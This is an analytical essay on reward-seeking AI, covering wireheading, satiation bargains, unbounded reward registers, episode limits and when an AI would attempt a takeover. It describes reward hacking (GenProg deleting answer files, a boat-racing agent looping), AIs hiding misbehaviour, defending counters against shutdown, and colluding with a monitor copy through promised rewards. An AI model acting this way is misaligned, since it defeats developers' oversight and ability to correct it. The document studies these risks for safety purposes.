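If one counter is enough, an AI that gained access to it might stop there. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked in a tweet that no superintelligent AI will bother with anything "harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, which quotes the tweet and is sympathetic to the argument, gives examples of easier options. An AI that could kill everyone to make more paperclips could instead bribe someone to change its source code, or fire gamma rays at its own memory to max out the counter. *Artificial intelligence wireheading* suggests that the most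 common failure of advanced AI would then be a system that "bricks" itself, ignoring commands and losing interest in everything else.

On this view, hackable rewards make an AI safer. An AI that can already reach its counter has no need to become more intelligent, so it stops before it becomes dangerous. Making the counter more secure could therefore increase the danger, because the AI would have to become more capable before it could cheat, and by then it might also be able to resist being switched off.

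The argument applies only to an AI that wants the counter to be full. An AI that wants paperclips, and judges plans by how many they would produce, would gain nothing from filling the counter without making any. An AI that wants the counter full has to keep it full, which gives it the motive for defence that Cohen describes.

The AI would have a reason not to edit its own beliefs so that it predicted a 100% chance of keeping its reward, even if doing so would spare it the work of defence. It would evaluate this plan with its current beliefs, and would foresee that its edited self would stop taking precautions and that someone would then turn off the computer. Schmidhuber's agent leaves its reward settings alone for a similar reason.

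An AI could also avoid a fight by leaving. If it needs only a counter and a power source, it could take both into deep space, where nobody is likely to look for them. This might be safer than attacking humanity if the AI is unsure of winning. But its power would eventually run out, and the people it left behind could build another powerful AI that might come after it. Once an AI has taken over, it has less reason to leave, because it no longer has to risk a fight with humans.

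The safety valve also depends on what developers do with an AI that bricks itself. They would probably change the design and try again, since a system that ignores commands is no use to them. Lehman and colleagues describe this pattern in experiments with GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software. In one case, a candidate program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and it and all its competitors then got perfect scores. In another, GenProg "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. The researchers closed such loopholes and eventually got better programs.

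Developers who did this with powerful AIs would keep discarding the ones that stopped early. They might end up with an AI that could reach its counter and prevent them from correcting it. The safety valve might therefore only delay a takeover.

### Satisfying cheap preferences before a takeover

Developers could also deliberately use the fact that some AIs want little. Alex Mallen argues for this in a 2026 essay for Redwood Research, comparing an AI's desire for reward to human hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies make sure people can get food honestly. Similarly, developers who withhold reward give a reward-seeker a reason to get it by subverting them.

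Mallen applies this to Cotra's takeover story, in which developers penalise the misbehaviour they catch and so teach the AI to hide it better. They continue until they no longer see any, and the AI eventually becomes confident enough to seize control. He thinks reliable rewards would have removed much of the AI's reason to do so.

To find out how much reward is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble. The gamble would have a 99% chance of giving the AI the outcome it wants most among those the developers could easily provide, and would otherwise give it a neutral outcome. The developers would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two options. They would then give it that reward after every task, unless they caught it undermining their control. Mallen calls the gamble's chance of success the satiation fraction,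 and developers could choose a value other than 0.99.

If no fixed payment is good enough, they could pay in lottery tickets. An AI that cooperated would win its favourite cheap outcome with probability

0.99 + 0.01 × task score

An invoice program that scored 0.7 would give the AI a 99.7% chance, so the AI would still have a small incentive to do better. If the developers caught it subverting them, its chance would be zero.

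The satiation fraction also determines when a takeover is worth attempting. Give the AI's favourite outcome a value of 1 and the neutral outcome a value of 0. Let s be the satiation fraction, q the AI's confidence that the developers will pay, and p its estimate of the chance that a takeover would succeed. Cooperation is worth s × q, and a takeover attempt is worth p. The AI gains by attempting a takeover only if

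p > s × q

With s = 0.99 and q = 0.9, the AI would attempt a takeover only if it considered success more than 89.1% likely. That threshold would fall to 45% if the developers gave it only half of what it wanted (s = 0.5). If s stayed at 0.99 but the AI trusted the developers only half the time (q = 0.5), the threshold would be 49.5%.

This calculation assumes that a successful takeover is worth no more than the best cheap outcome, which is reasonable if the AI wants only one full counter. But if the AI adds up counters and expects a takeover to give it a hundred full ones, a takeover is worth 100 and the threshold drops to 0.891 / 100, or about 0.9%. The developers' test might not reveal this, because it offers only cheap outcomes. Mallen acknowledges that the procedure gives no protection against ambitious preferences that the AI chooses not to reveal.

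The estimates of p and q could also be wrong. An AI may be overconfident about its chances, and Mallen notes that current models often attempt tasks that are too hard for them to complete reliably in one go. The AI may also distrust the developers, since they have so much influence over its beliefs. They could have trained it to believe that they had always kept their promises.

Mallen tried a version of the offer twice on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model could choose between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer, and a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It chose the donation once and declined to choose the other time, and in both conversations it denied having hidden preferences of this kind. This is very little evidence either way, partly because Mallen had accidentally made the donation at least as good as the gamble in the conversation where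 the model chose it.

The bargain stops working after a takeover, because it depends on the developers controlling something that the AI wants and could lose. Once the AI controls its own counter, they can't withhold the reward or offer any that the AI can't give itself. In the formula, p is now 1, while s × q is at most 0.99. Satiation might make a takeover less likely, but it gives people no leverage over an AI that has already taken over.

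### Minor motives after the main want is met

An AI could want several things at once. Suppose that 90% of its motivation is for reward and 10% is for honest work, and that it chooses the plan with the highest value of

0.9 × reward + 0.1 × honesty

It can't get its program to pass the tests, so it can either admit this or cheat.

| Plan | Ordinary reward | Maximum reward guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
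| Admit failure | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0 |
| Cheat | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |

With ordinary reward, the AI cheats. When it gets the maximum reward whatever it does, cheating earns it nothing extra, so its small motive for honesty is enough to make it act honestly.

Satiation can also make an AI more dangerous. Redwood Research expects a satiated AI that is 90% reward-seeking and 10% helpful, harmless and honest to behave much as if it were entirely helpful, harmless and honest. If the 10% is instead a desire for long-term power, the satiated AI would probably behave like a full power-seeker. Before a takeover, it would still be more cautious than a true power-seeker, because it would lose the guaranteed reward if it were caught. After a takeover, nobody could take that reward away as a punishment, so it would no longer have this reason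 to be cautious.

A minor motive could also be a preference for saving effort. Mallen suggests that a desire for reward may keep a model trying after its code has failed the tests ten times. If its reward were guaranteed, the model might give up sooner. That is a drawback for developers, but after a takeover, a preference for saving effort could limit how much the AI did to protect its counter.

Suppose an AI with the same 90:10 split could build a new defence that would raise its chance of keeping full reward from 99.9% to 99.99%. This would add 0.9 × 0.0009 = 0.00081 to the value of its plan. The AI would do better without the defence if building it reduced what its minor motive, with a weight of 0.1, could achieve by more than 0.81%. An AI that mainly wanted a full counter might therefore use one memory location for the counter, some resources to defend it, and most of the rest for something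 it cared about much less. If it cared slightly about people, they might fare quite well. If its minor motive were to build as many telescopes as possible, it could take the Earth apart for materials.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that developers try to shape a model's main desire in advance. They would teach the model to want a high score on its current task, hoping that training on flawed tests would strengthen this harmless desire instead of a more dangerous one. In deployment, they would tell the model that it gets the maximum score whatever it does, leaving its other motives to guide it. The score would deliberately not be a stored number. The proposal compares it to a school grade, because a student can take pride in having done what the teacher was looking for even if the teacher records the wrong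 grade.

Such an AI would have less to gain from a takeover and no counter to defend. It would also want a score only for its current episode, so additional copies would be worth nothing to it. However, the desire for a high score might displace the model's better motives during training, and a satiated model would then have little else to guide it. Satiation also wouldn't stop cheating that had become a reflex. The proposal appeared while experiments were still running, so it had no results to report.

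An AI's mixture of motives may also change over time. Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers suggests that even weak long-term goals could win out as an AI reflects on what it wants, because an AI that wants reward now has little reason to preserve that desire for later. The essay gives the example of an AI that mainly wants influence over how a deployed model behaves. Once developers deploy it, it has most of the influence it can get in the near term, so a slight interest in keeping that influence for longer could begin to drive its decisions, and it might try to take over a data centre, the company or the world.

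## Numbers without a maximum and the case for larger registers

An AI that wants the largest possible reward number can add memory when its counter is full. A register of M bits holds values from 0 to 2ᴹ − 1, so each extra bit roughly doubles the limit. Eight bits can store numbers up to 255, and nine bits up to 511. However many bits the AI has, one more would let it store a larger number.

Ordinary software already supports numbers with no fixed maximum. Python's default integers are arbitrary-length, which means they take up more memory as they get larger and don't wrap round to zero. One gigabyte can hold a number with about 2.4 billion decimal digits. If an AI could store one bit in each of the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, it could write a number with about 3 × 10⁴⁹ digits. It would then have a reason to go to Mars, because more atoms would let it store a larger number.

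As memory is added, the largest number a single register can hold also grows much faster than the total across separate counters. A thousand full 8-bit counters add up to 255,000, while the same 8,000 bits joined into one register can hold a number with 2,409 digits. An AI that wanted to increase either number could use all the matter it could reach.

### Where the argument appears

Roman Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) suggests that a machine too eager for reward might convert the matter of the entire universe into memory, where it could write "a progressively larger number" representing its total utility. This one-sentence argument appears in a list of possible failures, without a calculation. The list also includes reward inflation, in which a machine gives itself 10, 100 or 1,000,000 points for an action that used to earn one. With a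 fixed register, that machine would soon reach the maximum, and it would need more memory only to store a larger number.

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of chapter 8 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, suggests that an AI told to maximise a reward signal might simply manipulate the signal. It separately discusses runaway use of resources, with the example of an AI that wants exactly ten paperclips and keeps working to become more certain that there really are ten. Cohen's agent that worries about comets has the same motive. An AI with that motive would use resources to protect a full register even if the register could never grow.

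In Gwern's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, an AI in training reads about Clippy, a fictional paperclip-making AI, and begins to suspect that it is Clippy. It imagines seizing the computers that run its reward function, setting the function to higher values, and taking over the world so that nobody can damage the computers. The AI has no need for paperclips because it can set its reward directly, but *Artificial intelligence wireheading* groups the story with others in which an AI turns the world into paperclips because each one adds to its reward number. Gwern's AI gathers huge amounts of computing power for planning, hacking and fighting, but never to store a bigger reward. At the end, it launches the Earth's remaining missiles because it isn't completely certain that the universe is empty.

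Readers discuss the larger register in their comments on Gwern's story. One commenter, jbash, points out that an AI in this position should first find out how its rewards are represented, to avoid causing an overflow. Another, acgt, imagines the AI "building a ton of new storage" for a number it can't yet represent, and asks how it could tell that the new number was better. jbash later jokingly proposes a new rule that AI programmers should avoid arbitrary-length integers.

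None of these works reports an AI that tried to enlarge its reward register. The argument rests on reasoning about what a reward-seeking AI would want, and it could fail in several ways.

### Whether the limit is part of the goal

Like Schmidhuber's agent, an AI might judge a larger register by its present goal and see no benefit in it. Yampolskiy quotes an example from the researcher Steve Omohundro: a chess machine whose goal is to win games has no reason to just raise its stored count of wins.

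A reward-seeking AI with an 8-bit register could apply the same test to a plan to build a 16-bit one. The result depends on whether the AI wants the top reading of its present register or the largest number its reward register can hold.

| Plan | Value to an AI that wants a reading of up to 255 | Value to an AI that wants the largest number |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 8-bit register at 255 | 255 | 255 |
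| Build a 16-bit register and fill it | 255 | 65,535 |

Both AIs evaluate the plan by their present goals, but only one has a reason to build a larger register. Judging by the present goal therefore protects against larger registers only if the goal itself includes the 8-bit limit. An AI that regards that limit as an inconvenience of its hardware would remove it.

Yampolskiy doubts that AIs would reliably protect their goals. Suppose an AI predicts the consequences of changing its reward function with 99% accuracy. One in a hundred of its decisions to modify itself would then be wrong, and he argues that a machine making trillions of decisions per second would go wrong as soon as it was turned on. This calculation assumes that the machine constantly reconsiders its goals. It could avoid most of the risk by leaving them alone. A mistaken edit could also just as well make its goal easier to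 satisfy.

He also suggests that an AI that fully understood its own design might decide that its real aim was to fulfil goals in general, and switch to an easier one. He describes an early program, Eurisko, that did something similar. Douglas Lenat designed it in the late 1970s to make discoveries, and it could change its own heuristics and goals. Lenat often left it running overnight and found it idle in the morning. It had changed its rules to value avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Eurisko was far too simple to be much evidence about a powerful AI, but the goal it ended up with needed no extra memory.

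### Numbers the AI can't represent

An AI might also be unable to recognise that a larger register is better. In the discussion of Gwern's story, Charlie Steiner suggests that an AI might not set its reward to infinity because it predicts future rewards in its current number format, which may be unable to represent infinity. As acgt replies, any finite number too large for the format would pose the same problem.

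For example, suppose the AI's planning software stores predicted rewards as 64-bit floating-point numbers, which go up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. The software assigns a higher value to a full 1,000-bit register than to a full 999-bit one. But a full 1,024-bit register exceeds the format's finite range, so the software records its value as infinity, as it does for a register of 2,000 bits or a billion bits. An AI that relied on these predictions would have no reason to make the register larger than 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes.

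The AI could get around the 128-byte limit by comparing the lengths of the registers instead of the numbers inside them. People do something similar when they recognise that 10¹⁰⁰¹ is larger than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ without writing out either number. The AI can also compare risky plans this way, because halving the probability of a reward cancels out about one extra bit. The limit might hold for rigid planning software, but probably not for an AI that can reason about mathematics.

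An AI that stores its reward as a floating-point number could set it to infinity instead of building more memory. If the AI accepts infinity as the highest reward, extra memory can't increase it. But expected value can't rank plans that have different chances of infinite reward, and acgt points out that almost any plan, including doing nothing, has some tiny chance of leading there, so the AI might "just sit there".

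The AI could choose between plans by comparing their chances of reaching infinity, and it would then behave much like an AI that wants a full counter. This works only if the AI considers all infinities equal. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that for every infinite set there is a larger one, so an AI that wanted the largest infinity would still have no maximum.

### Large numbers in short programs

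The AI may not need much memory if its register can hold a description of a number. In *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits*, John Tromp (2026) looks for the largest number that a 64-bit program can produce. The largest ordinary 64-bit integer is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. But 64 bits can also hold the eight characters 9^999999, which the calculator program bc evaluates as a number with 954,242 digits. In binary, that number would take up almost 400 kilobytes.

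Tromp also presents a 49-bit program whose result is larger than Graham's number, which Martin Gardner described in 1977 as the largest ever used in a serious mathematical proof. The definition of Graham's number uses arrows for repeated operations. 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 3³, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many 3s, each one an exponent of the 3 below it. A tower of only five 3s has more digits than the Earth has atoms. The definition begins with 3↑↑↑↑3, uses the result as the number of arrows in the next expression, and continues like this for 64 steps.

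The 49-bit program is written in the lambda calculus, a language made up only of functions, with no built-in numbers or arithmetic. It represents the number 2 by a function that applies another function twice. This takes 16 of the 49 bits, and the remaining bits apply functions to one another so that the repetitions multiply. Tromp shows that the program repeats one operation 2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶) times, and that every two repetitions outgrow one step in the definition of Graham's number. Since that definition has only 64 steps, the program's result is far larger than Graham's number. His preprint has not been peer reviewed, but the proof is only about a page long.

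An AI that wanted its register to represent a huge number could therefore write this seven-byte program and exceed any number it could write out in binary. It wouldn't need to take over anything beyond its own register.

Whether the program counts as a huge reward depends on how the AI thinks of the number. Training software that read the same 49 bits as an ordinary integer would get about 155 trillion. It wouldn't run the program, and no physical computer could finish running it. If the AI wants a high reading from such software, compact notation doesn't help, and the AI still has a reason to add memory. If it cares about the number the bits describe, it can get an enormous reward without anyone calculating that number.

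The AI might even invent its own notation. Tromp notes that whatever number N someone finds, someone else can define a language in which the single bit 0 means N + 1. He considers this cheating, though he thinks nobody can define cheating precisely in advance. An AI willing to cheat could decide that one bit stood for Graham's number, and later for Graham's number plus one. It could continue forever without using more memory, but it would never have the largest possible reward.

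### Why extra memory would still help

If the AI keeps to one notation, extra bits become useful again. A register of a given length can hold a limited number of patterns, so there is a largest number it can describe, and a longer register can describe a larger one. Tromp gives a 61-bit program whose result is vastly larger than that of the 49-bit program. He also mentions programs of 100 bits and 1,850 bits that pass the famously large numbers TREE(3) and Loader's number. An extra bit only doubles the limit of an ordinary binary integer, but a few extra bits in a program can increase its result far more.

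Mathematicians use busy beaver functions to describe the limit for each program length. Tibor Radó introduced the original in 1962 for Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. It gives the largest number of steps that a machine with n internal states can take and still stop. Tromp uses a similar function, the largest output of an n-bit program in lambda calculus. Its first 36 values are known.

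No program can calculate all the values of Radó's function. If one could, people could find out whether any given machine would ever stop by looking up the maximum for machines of that size and running the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question for every machine. Mathematicians have found the maximum for machines with up to five states, but Tromp says we may never know it for six, because some six-state machines are closely related to very hard mathematical problems.

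This means an AI can increase its reward by searching for better programs as well as by building more memory. In Tromp's earlier version, *The largest number representable in 64 bits* (2023), the shortest program to output a number larger than Graham's number had 63 bits. By 2026, participants in an online programming challenge had reduced this to 49. An AI with a fixed register could keep searching in the same way, and there is no general method for confirming that it has found the best program. Even a 64-bit register could therefore give it a use for unlimited computing power.

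Changing the notation can't replace extra memory indefinitely. Tromp describes an optimal notation, which does at least as well as any other if it gets a fixed number of extra bits. Let B(n) be the largest number that n bits can describe in the optimal notation, and b(n) the largest in a rival notation. For some constant c,

B(n + c) ≥ b(n)

The constant c depends on the rival notation but not on n. If c is 200, adding 200 bits to the register is at least as good as switching to the rival. Compact notation lets an AI store enormous numbers in little memory, which might satisfy an AI that would settle for a large number. But an AI that always wants a larger one can still increase its reward by adding memory.

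### Wants with no best plan

The philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter wine, which improves every day and belongs to someone who will live forever. There is no best day to drink it, because waiting one more day would always be better. But an owner who always waits will never drink the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

Suppose an AI can write its reward only once. It adds one bit to its register each day, and has to stop building when it writes the number. Waiting another day always roughly doubles the reward, but an AI that always waits gets nothing. For every plan that ends in a reward there is a better one, so the goal of maximising reward doesn't determine when the AI should stop.

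The risk of losing the register doesn't necessarily make the AI stop waiting. Suppose that each day there is a 10% chance that an accident destroys the register. Waiting another day still multiplies the expected reward by about 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an AI that cares only about expected reward will keep waiting. The register has only about a 4% chance of surviving 30 days, but the expected value of waiting that long is about 45 million times that of writing the number at the start. If the AI keeps waiting, an accident will almost certainly destroy the register before it writes any number.

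With a fixed deadline, the AI would again have a best plan. If it can reach only a limited amount of matter before the deadline, it should turn all of that matter into memory and write the number just in time. Daily rewards would also avoid the problem, because the AI could fill its present register each day and keep building. It would still want more memory, but it wouldn't have to choose between building and being rewarded.

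In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, one reader recalls Herbert Simon's observation that people usually "satisfice", choosing an option that is good enough and then moving on to the next problem. An AI with this habit would stop at some large number even if a larger one were available. Another reader replies that human minds are products of evolution, and that designers could build an AI to maximise a single quantity. Whether an AI would always want more would depend on how it made decisions as well as on what it counted as reward.

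### How much a larger number is worth

An AI might care less and less about each additional unit of reward. Let N be the number in the register. A linear AI assigns it a value of N, so a number twice as large is worth twice as much. A logarithmic AI assigns it a value of log₂(N + 1), so each doubling adds about the same amount. A bounded AI might assign it a value of N / (N + 255), which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

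| Full register | Linear value | Logarithmic value | Bounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 255 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 16 bits | 65,535 | 16 | 0.996 |
| 32 bits | 4,294,967,295 | 32 | 0.99999994 |

All three AIs prefer a larger register, but they would give up very different amounts to get one. The linear AI would give up almost anything to go from 16 bits to 32. The logarithmic AI would double the value it gets, so it would treat memory much as a paperclip-maximiser treats paperclips. The bounded AI would gain less than 0.004, and even a slight preference for doing something else could outweigh that.

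Suppose each AI has to choose between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of a reward of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹), with no reward if the gamble fails.

| How the AI values reward | Certain reward of 1 | One-in-a-million chance of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | About 10²⁹⁵ |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 0.001 |
| Bounded | 0.0039 | 0.000001 |

The linear AI takes the gamble, and the other two refuse it. For the linear AI, about twenty extra bits offset odds of one in a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The AI in Gwern's story reasons similarly. It assigns only a 0.001% probability to being Clippy, but the rewards it imagines are so large that it starts to favour the actions Clippy would take.

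A linear AI would also be very hard to deter. If developers threatened it with a penalty of a trillion points for attempting a takeover, about forty extra bits in the register would offset the penalty. If the takeover had only a one-in-a-million chance of success, the AI would need about sixty. Extra bits could offset any finite penalty in this way if the AI expected to control a register with no fixed size.

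The logarithmic AI is more cautious only while the possible rewards are fairly small. It would accept the one-in-a-million gamble if the prize were larger than 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which takes up 125 kilobytes. If the AI accepts compact notation, seven bytes are enough to store such a prize, since even the logarithm of Graham's number is far larger than a million.

The bounded AI would refuse a one-in-a-million gamble however large the prize, because that chance can never be worth more than 0.000001 to it. But a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth only 0.0039 to this AI, so it would prefer a 1% chance of a very large number. If developers could guarantee it a reward of 65,535, it would gamble only if its chance of winning were better than about 99.6%. A bounded AI is easy to deter only if it already has most of what it wants, which is also the idea behind satiation.

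### Agents that count only 0 and 1

The forum proposal for binary rewards goes further and makes every large number worthless. Its agent can receive any reward R, but it makes decisions as if the reward were

R′ = R if R is 0 or 1, and R′ = 0 otherwise

The proposal changes how the agent makes decisions because changing the reward function wouldn't be enough. If developers limited the function to outputs of 0 and 1, an agent that wanted a large number could rewrite it. An agent that used R′ would treat a reward of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as 0, so it would choose a certain 1 over the gamble, and even over a certain 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

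This would cause trouble in ordinary training. The invoice program that passes seven of ten tests gets a reward of 0.7, which the agent would count as 0. It would also count 0.9 as 0, so it would have no reason to improve a program it couldn't get completely right. If the agent instead treated every reward above 1 as 1 and left smaller rewards unchanged, it would care about partial success and still have no use for a larger register.

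A binary agent may still want to take over if this would make a reward of 1 more likely. Suppose humans catch and punish 90% of takeover attempts, and wrongly punish 5% of agents that behave well. If unpunished agents always get a reward of 1, a takeover attempt gives the agent a 10% chance of that reward and good behaviour gives it a 95% chance, so the agent would choose to behave well.

To protect innocent agents, the proposal is for humans to roll a die whenever they detect a takeover, and punish the agent only on a six. In the example, this would raise the chance of reward from 95% to about 99% for good behaviour, and from 10% to 85% for a takeover attempt. Behaving well would still be the better choice, but its advantage would shrink from 85 percentage points to about 14, so smaller errors in the agent's estimates could change its decision.

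The proposal's author doesn't think the plan would be safe and isn't sure anyone knows how to build such an agent. A superintelligent AI might take over within milliseconds, before any human could punish it. Automatic monitoring would be faster, but the author expects a superintelligence to fool it. Running the AI in encrypted form could make escape harder but would also stop humans from examining the AI's thinking.

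After a takeover, an agent whose reward is either 0 or 1 would have no use for a larger register, infinity or a clever notation for large numbers. It could write 1 and then focus on keeping it there. But if it added up its rewards over time, the total would have no maximum unless something limited the number of rewards.

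## The return computed for an episode

An AI that wants a high return may face two limits: the discount factor γ, and the end of the episode, after which no further rewards count. If no single reward can exceed 1, the highest possible return over an endless episode is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, this comes to 100. Without discounting, an episode of T steps has a highest return of T.

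| Highest return | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | No end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 63.4 | 99.996 | 100 |
| No discounting | 100 | 1,000 | No maximum |

An AI that discounts reward by a factor of 0.99 per step gets half of its maximum return of 100 from the first 69 steps, and everything after the thousandth step adds at most 0.004. If each step took a minute, the AI would have almost no reason to prepare for a comet due to hit tomorrow. But its horizon moves forward with it, like the window in Ring and Orseau's model, so it would keep working after a thousand steps and would always want to secure the next few hours.

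Discounting limits the return only if something also limits the rewards. An AI that added a bit to its register at every step would roughly double its reward each time. Even after discounting, each reward would be about 1.98 times the one before, so the return would have no maximum.

Training may also teach an AI not to care about very high returns. Some methods limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20%, so beyond a certain point a higher return brings no extra reinforcement. Mallen suggests that a model trained this way might value return on a scale with an upper limit. Even an endless episode would then have only limited value to the model.

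### Control over the end of the episode

Anthropic describes an old example of an AI playing a boat-racing game that gave rewards at checkpoints. The AI circled the checkpoints endlessly instead of finishing the race, which earned it a higher score. The block-pushing agent also collected extra rewards by blocking a camera to keep its episode going.

Prolonging an episode increases the return only if rewards arrive along the way. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end, so the invoice model gets nothing until it submits its program. If it controlled the grader, it could submit immediately and receive 1.0, and a longer episode would not increase its return.

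An AI's desire for return can therefore be fully satisfied if each reward has a maximum and the AI can't postpone the end of the episode, because its return then has a maximum too. If it can postpone the end and keep collecting undiscounted rewards, its return has no maximum, and it could use any amount of resources to keep the episode going.

It isn't always obvious where an episode ends. Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode", a natural unit such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, from the "incentivized episode", the span that training pushes the model to care about. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivized episode could be much shorter than six months but not longer, because no update could reflect anything that happened after 1 July.

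In a 2020 experiment that Carlsmith discusses, Krueger and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of episode match. Each day, an agent could take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If a day was the whole episode, training should have taught the agent to take the 1. Agents trained by simple policy-gradient methods, which directly reinforce rewarded actions, learned to take the 1. Other agents were trained by Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Their algorithm was supposed to ignore rewards on later days, but some of them learned to give the 10 to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time.

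A model can also want things beyond the period that training rewards. In Carlsmith's example, developers train an AI to collect gold coins within ten minutes, and it learns to want as many as possible over all time. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about the next trillion.

Developers could unintentionally create a very long episode by continuing to train a model during deployment. Redwood Research describes a setup in which developers reward each action for its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment. The model might then treat the deployment as one episode. If it took over, it could keep the deployment going for as long as its hardware lasted.

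### Return on a single action

Mallen distinguishes an AI that wants a high reward on its current episode from one that wants a high return on its current action. If the only reward comes at the end and is undiscounted, as in the invoice episode, the two AIs behave identically, so training can't favour one over the other.

A model that wants the highest total reward for the episode can behave differently from one that wants only the highest return on its current action when rewards arrive at several points. Suppose the invoice model gets 0.1 for its first working draft, then learns that the developers may take this reward back. It has a reason to stop them if it wants the highest total, but not if it wants only the return on its current action, because the 0.1 came earlier and isn't part of that return.

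An AI that wants return on the action has, in effect, a new goal at every step. This causes little trouble under ordinary discounting, because the goals at successive steps weight all remaining rewards in the same proportions, so the AI can leave later decisions to later steps. The goals can conflict if developers score actions separately, for example by giving each one its own approval score.

Mallen thinks such conflicts could make a takeover harder. A takeover needs many actions, and when choosing the last few, the AI could seize the reward system and give the maximum reward only to those actions. Parfit's hitchhiker is a similar problem in philosophy. A driver offers to rescue someone stranded in the desert in exchange for payment in town, but once in town, the hitchhiker has no selfish reason to pay. A driver who foresees this will refuse to help. Similarly, an AI choosing an early action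 might refuse to contribute to a takeover if it foresees that only the last actions will be rewarded.

But rewarding earlier actions would take almost no resources, so even a slight concern for them could be enough to make the promise believable. Another problem could arise if the AI expected the maximum reward for every action, whether or not that action helped. At each step, it would then prefer to leave the risky work to other steps. Mallen still considers cooperation quite plausible, and doesn't think developers should rely on these difficulties for safety.

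### What happens after the last reward

If an AI takes over, gives itself the maximum score, and its episode ends an hour later, it may be indifferent to everything that follows. In a transcript that OpenAI published, a model deciding how to answer a survey reasoned that "we only care about grade for this conversation". An AI with this attitude would have no use for more resources once it had its grade. But people could still be unable to regain control if it had killed most of them or left automated defences running.

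The same model could also start another episode and want a high return on that one. A series of one-hour episodes might continue for centuries, with each run inheriting the machines that earlier runs seized. If each run cared only about its own hour, none would begin a comet defence that took a year to build. Simultaneous runs might fight over hardware. According to Mallen, one instance of a reward-seeker would happily report another's misconduct to get a reward for itself.

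The AI might instead identify with its weights and want a high return for every run of the same model. If no run can get more than 1, an AI that wants a high average return can't do better than 1, but one that wants a high total can always gain by starting more runs. If the shortest run that counts takes one second on one chip, a million chips could produce 86.4 billion units of reward a day, and another million would double that. An AI that wants a high total could therefore use as much matter as one that adds up the values of separate counters.

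Mallen also mentions AIs that want to score higher than other attempts at the same task. Training that compares attempts could encourage this, because sabotaging the others would raise a model's advantage (its score minus the average). Giving every attempt 1.0 wouldn't satisfy such an AI, since none would be above average. With ten attempts, its best result would be 1.0 for itself and 0 for the other nine, an advantage of 0.9. With a thousand attempts its advantage could reach 0.999, so it would have little to gain from adding more attempts.

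### Rewards for past episodes

If someone has saved a transcript of the model's actions, they can also give it a new score long after the episode ended and use it for another update. An AI that wanted its actions to receive reward might care about that new score even if it came years later.

After a takeover, the AI could go through the saved transcripts and change every score to 1.0. Its desire for high scores on these episodes could be fully satisfied, because the number of past episodes is fixed. The total reward for a million episodes would be at most a million, and the AI would need only enough computing power to process each episode once. It would need more if it also counted repeated updates.

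The prospect of such rewards could help cause a takeover. Developers may use a copy of a model as a monitor, which reads the model's work and reports misconduct. The model could promise the monitor a reward after a takeover for keeping quiet. Suppose the monitor expects a reward of 0.7 for reporting an attack, and nothing for keeping quiet if the takeover fails or the model breaks its promise. If the promised reward is 1, the monitor gains by keeping quiet only if it is more than 70% confident of receiving it. If the promised reward is 1,000, and the monitor values that 1,000 times as much as a reward of 1, it needs to be only slightly more than 0.07% confident. Developers could remove the incentive to keep quiet by guaranteeing the monitor a reward of 1 for honest reports, but only if the monitor placed no extra value on rewards above 1.

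The monitor might not care about rewards in the distant future. Mallen also suggests that developers could avoid saving the monitor's transcripts, so that nobody could use them for training later. But Redwood Research argues that whoever ends up in power will probably reward the AIs that helped them, because doing so would take so few resources. An AI that foresees this might help a future ruler who has never contacted it or promised it anything. It might also suspect that it is in a simulation run by an AI that has taken over and wants to reward such help.

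### When training has ended

Developers may stop training a model once they deploy it. If they stop, nobody computes a return, and "the current episode" may not refer to anything. An AI that then took over would have even stronger evidence that its training was over. Mallen calls a reward-seeker's behaviour "quite underdetermined" when it can see how much its own work has changed its surroundings and knows that its developers don't train deployed models.

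A model might learn to behave well because its grader rewards good behaviour. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raises the question of whether such a model would still behave well in deployment, where there may be no clear grader.

A reward-seeker that wanted a good verdict from a grader could still pursue one after training ended. OpenAI uses "grader" for a reward model in training, an evaluation grader in testing, or a monitor in deployment, so the AI could seek the monitor's approval. If it took over, it could replace the monitor with one that approved everything.

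The AI could act as if it were still in training, however small the chance that it is. Suppose it puts that chance at one in a million. If it wants only reward on the current episode, its choice makes no difference to it in the other 999,999 cases, so it should do whatever would score best in training. Mallen calls this conditioning on being in training.

After a takeover, this AI would look for the most likely way its apparent success could be part of its training. It might decide that the takeover was a simulated test and do what it expected the testers to reward, which could mean handing back control. If it believed the test rewarded holding on to power, it would keep fighting.

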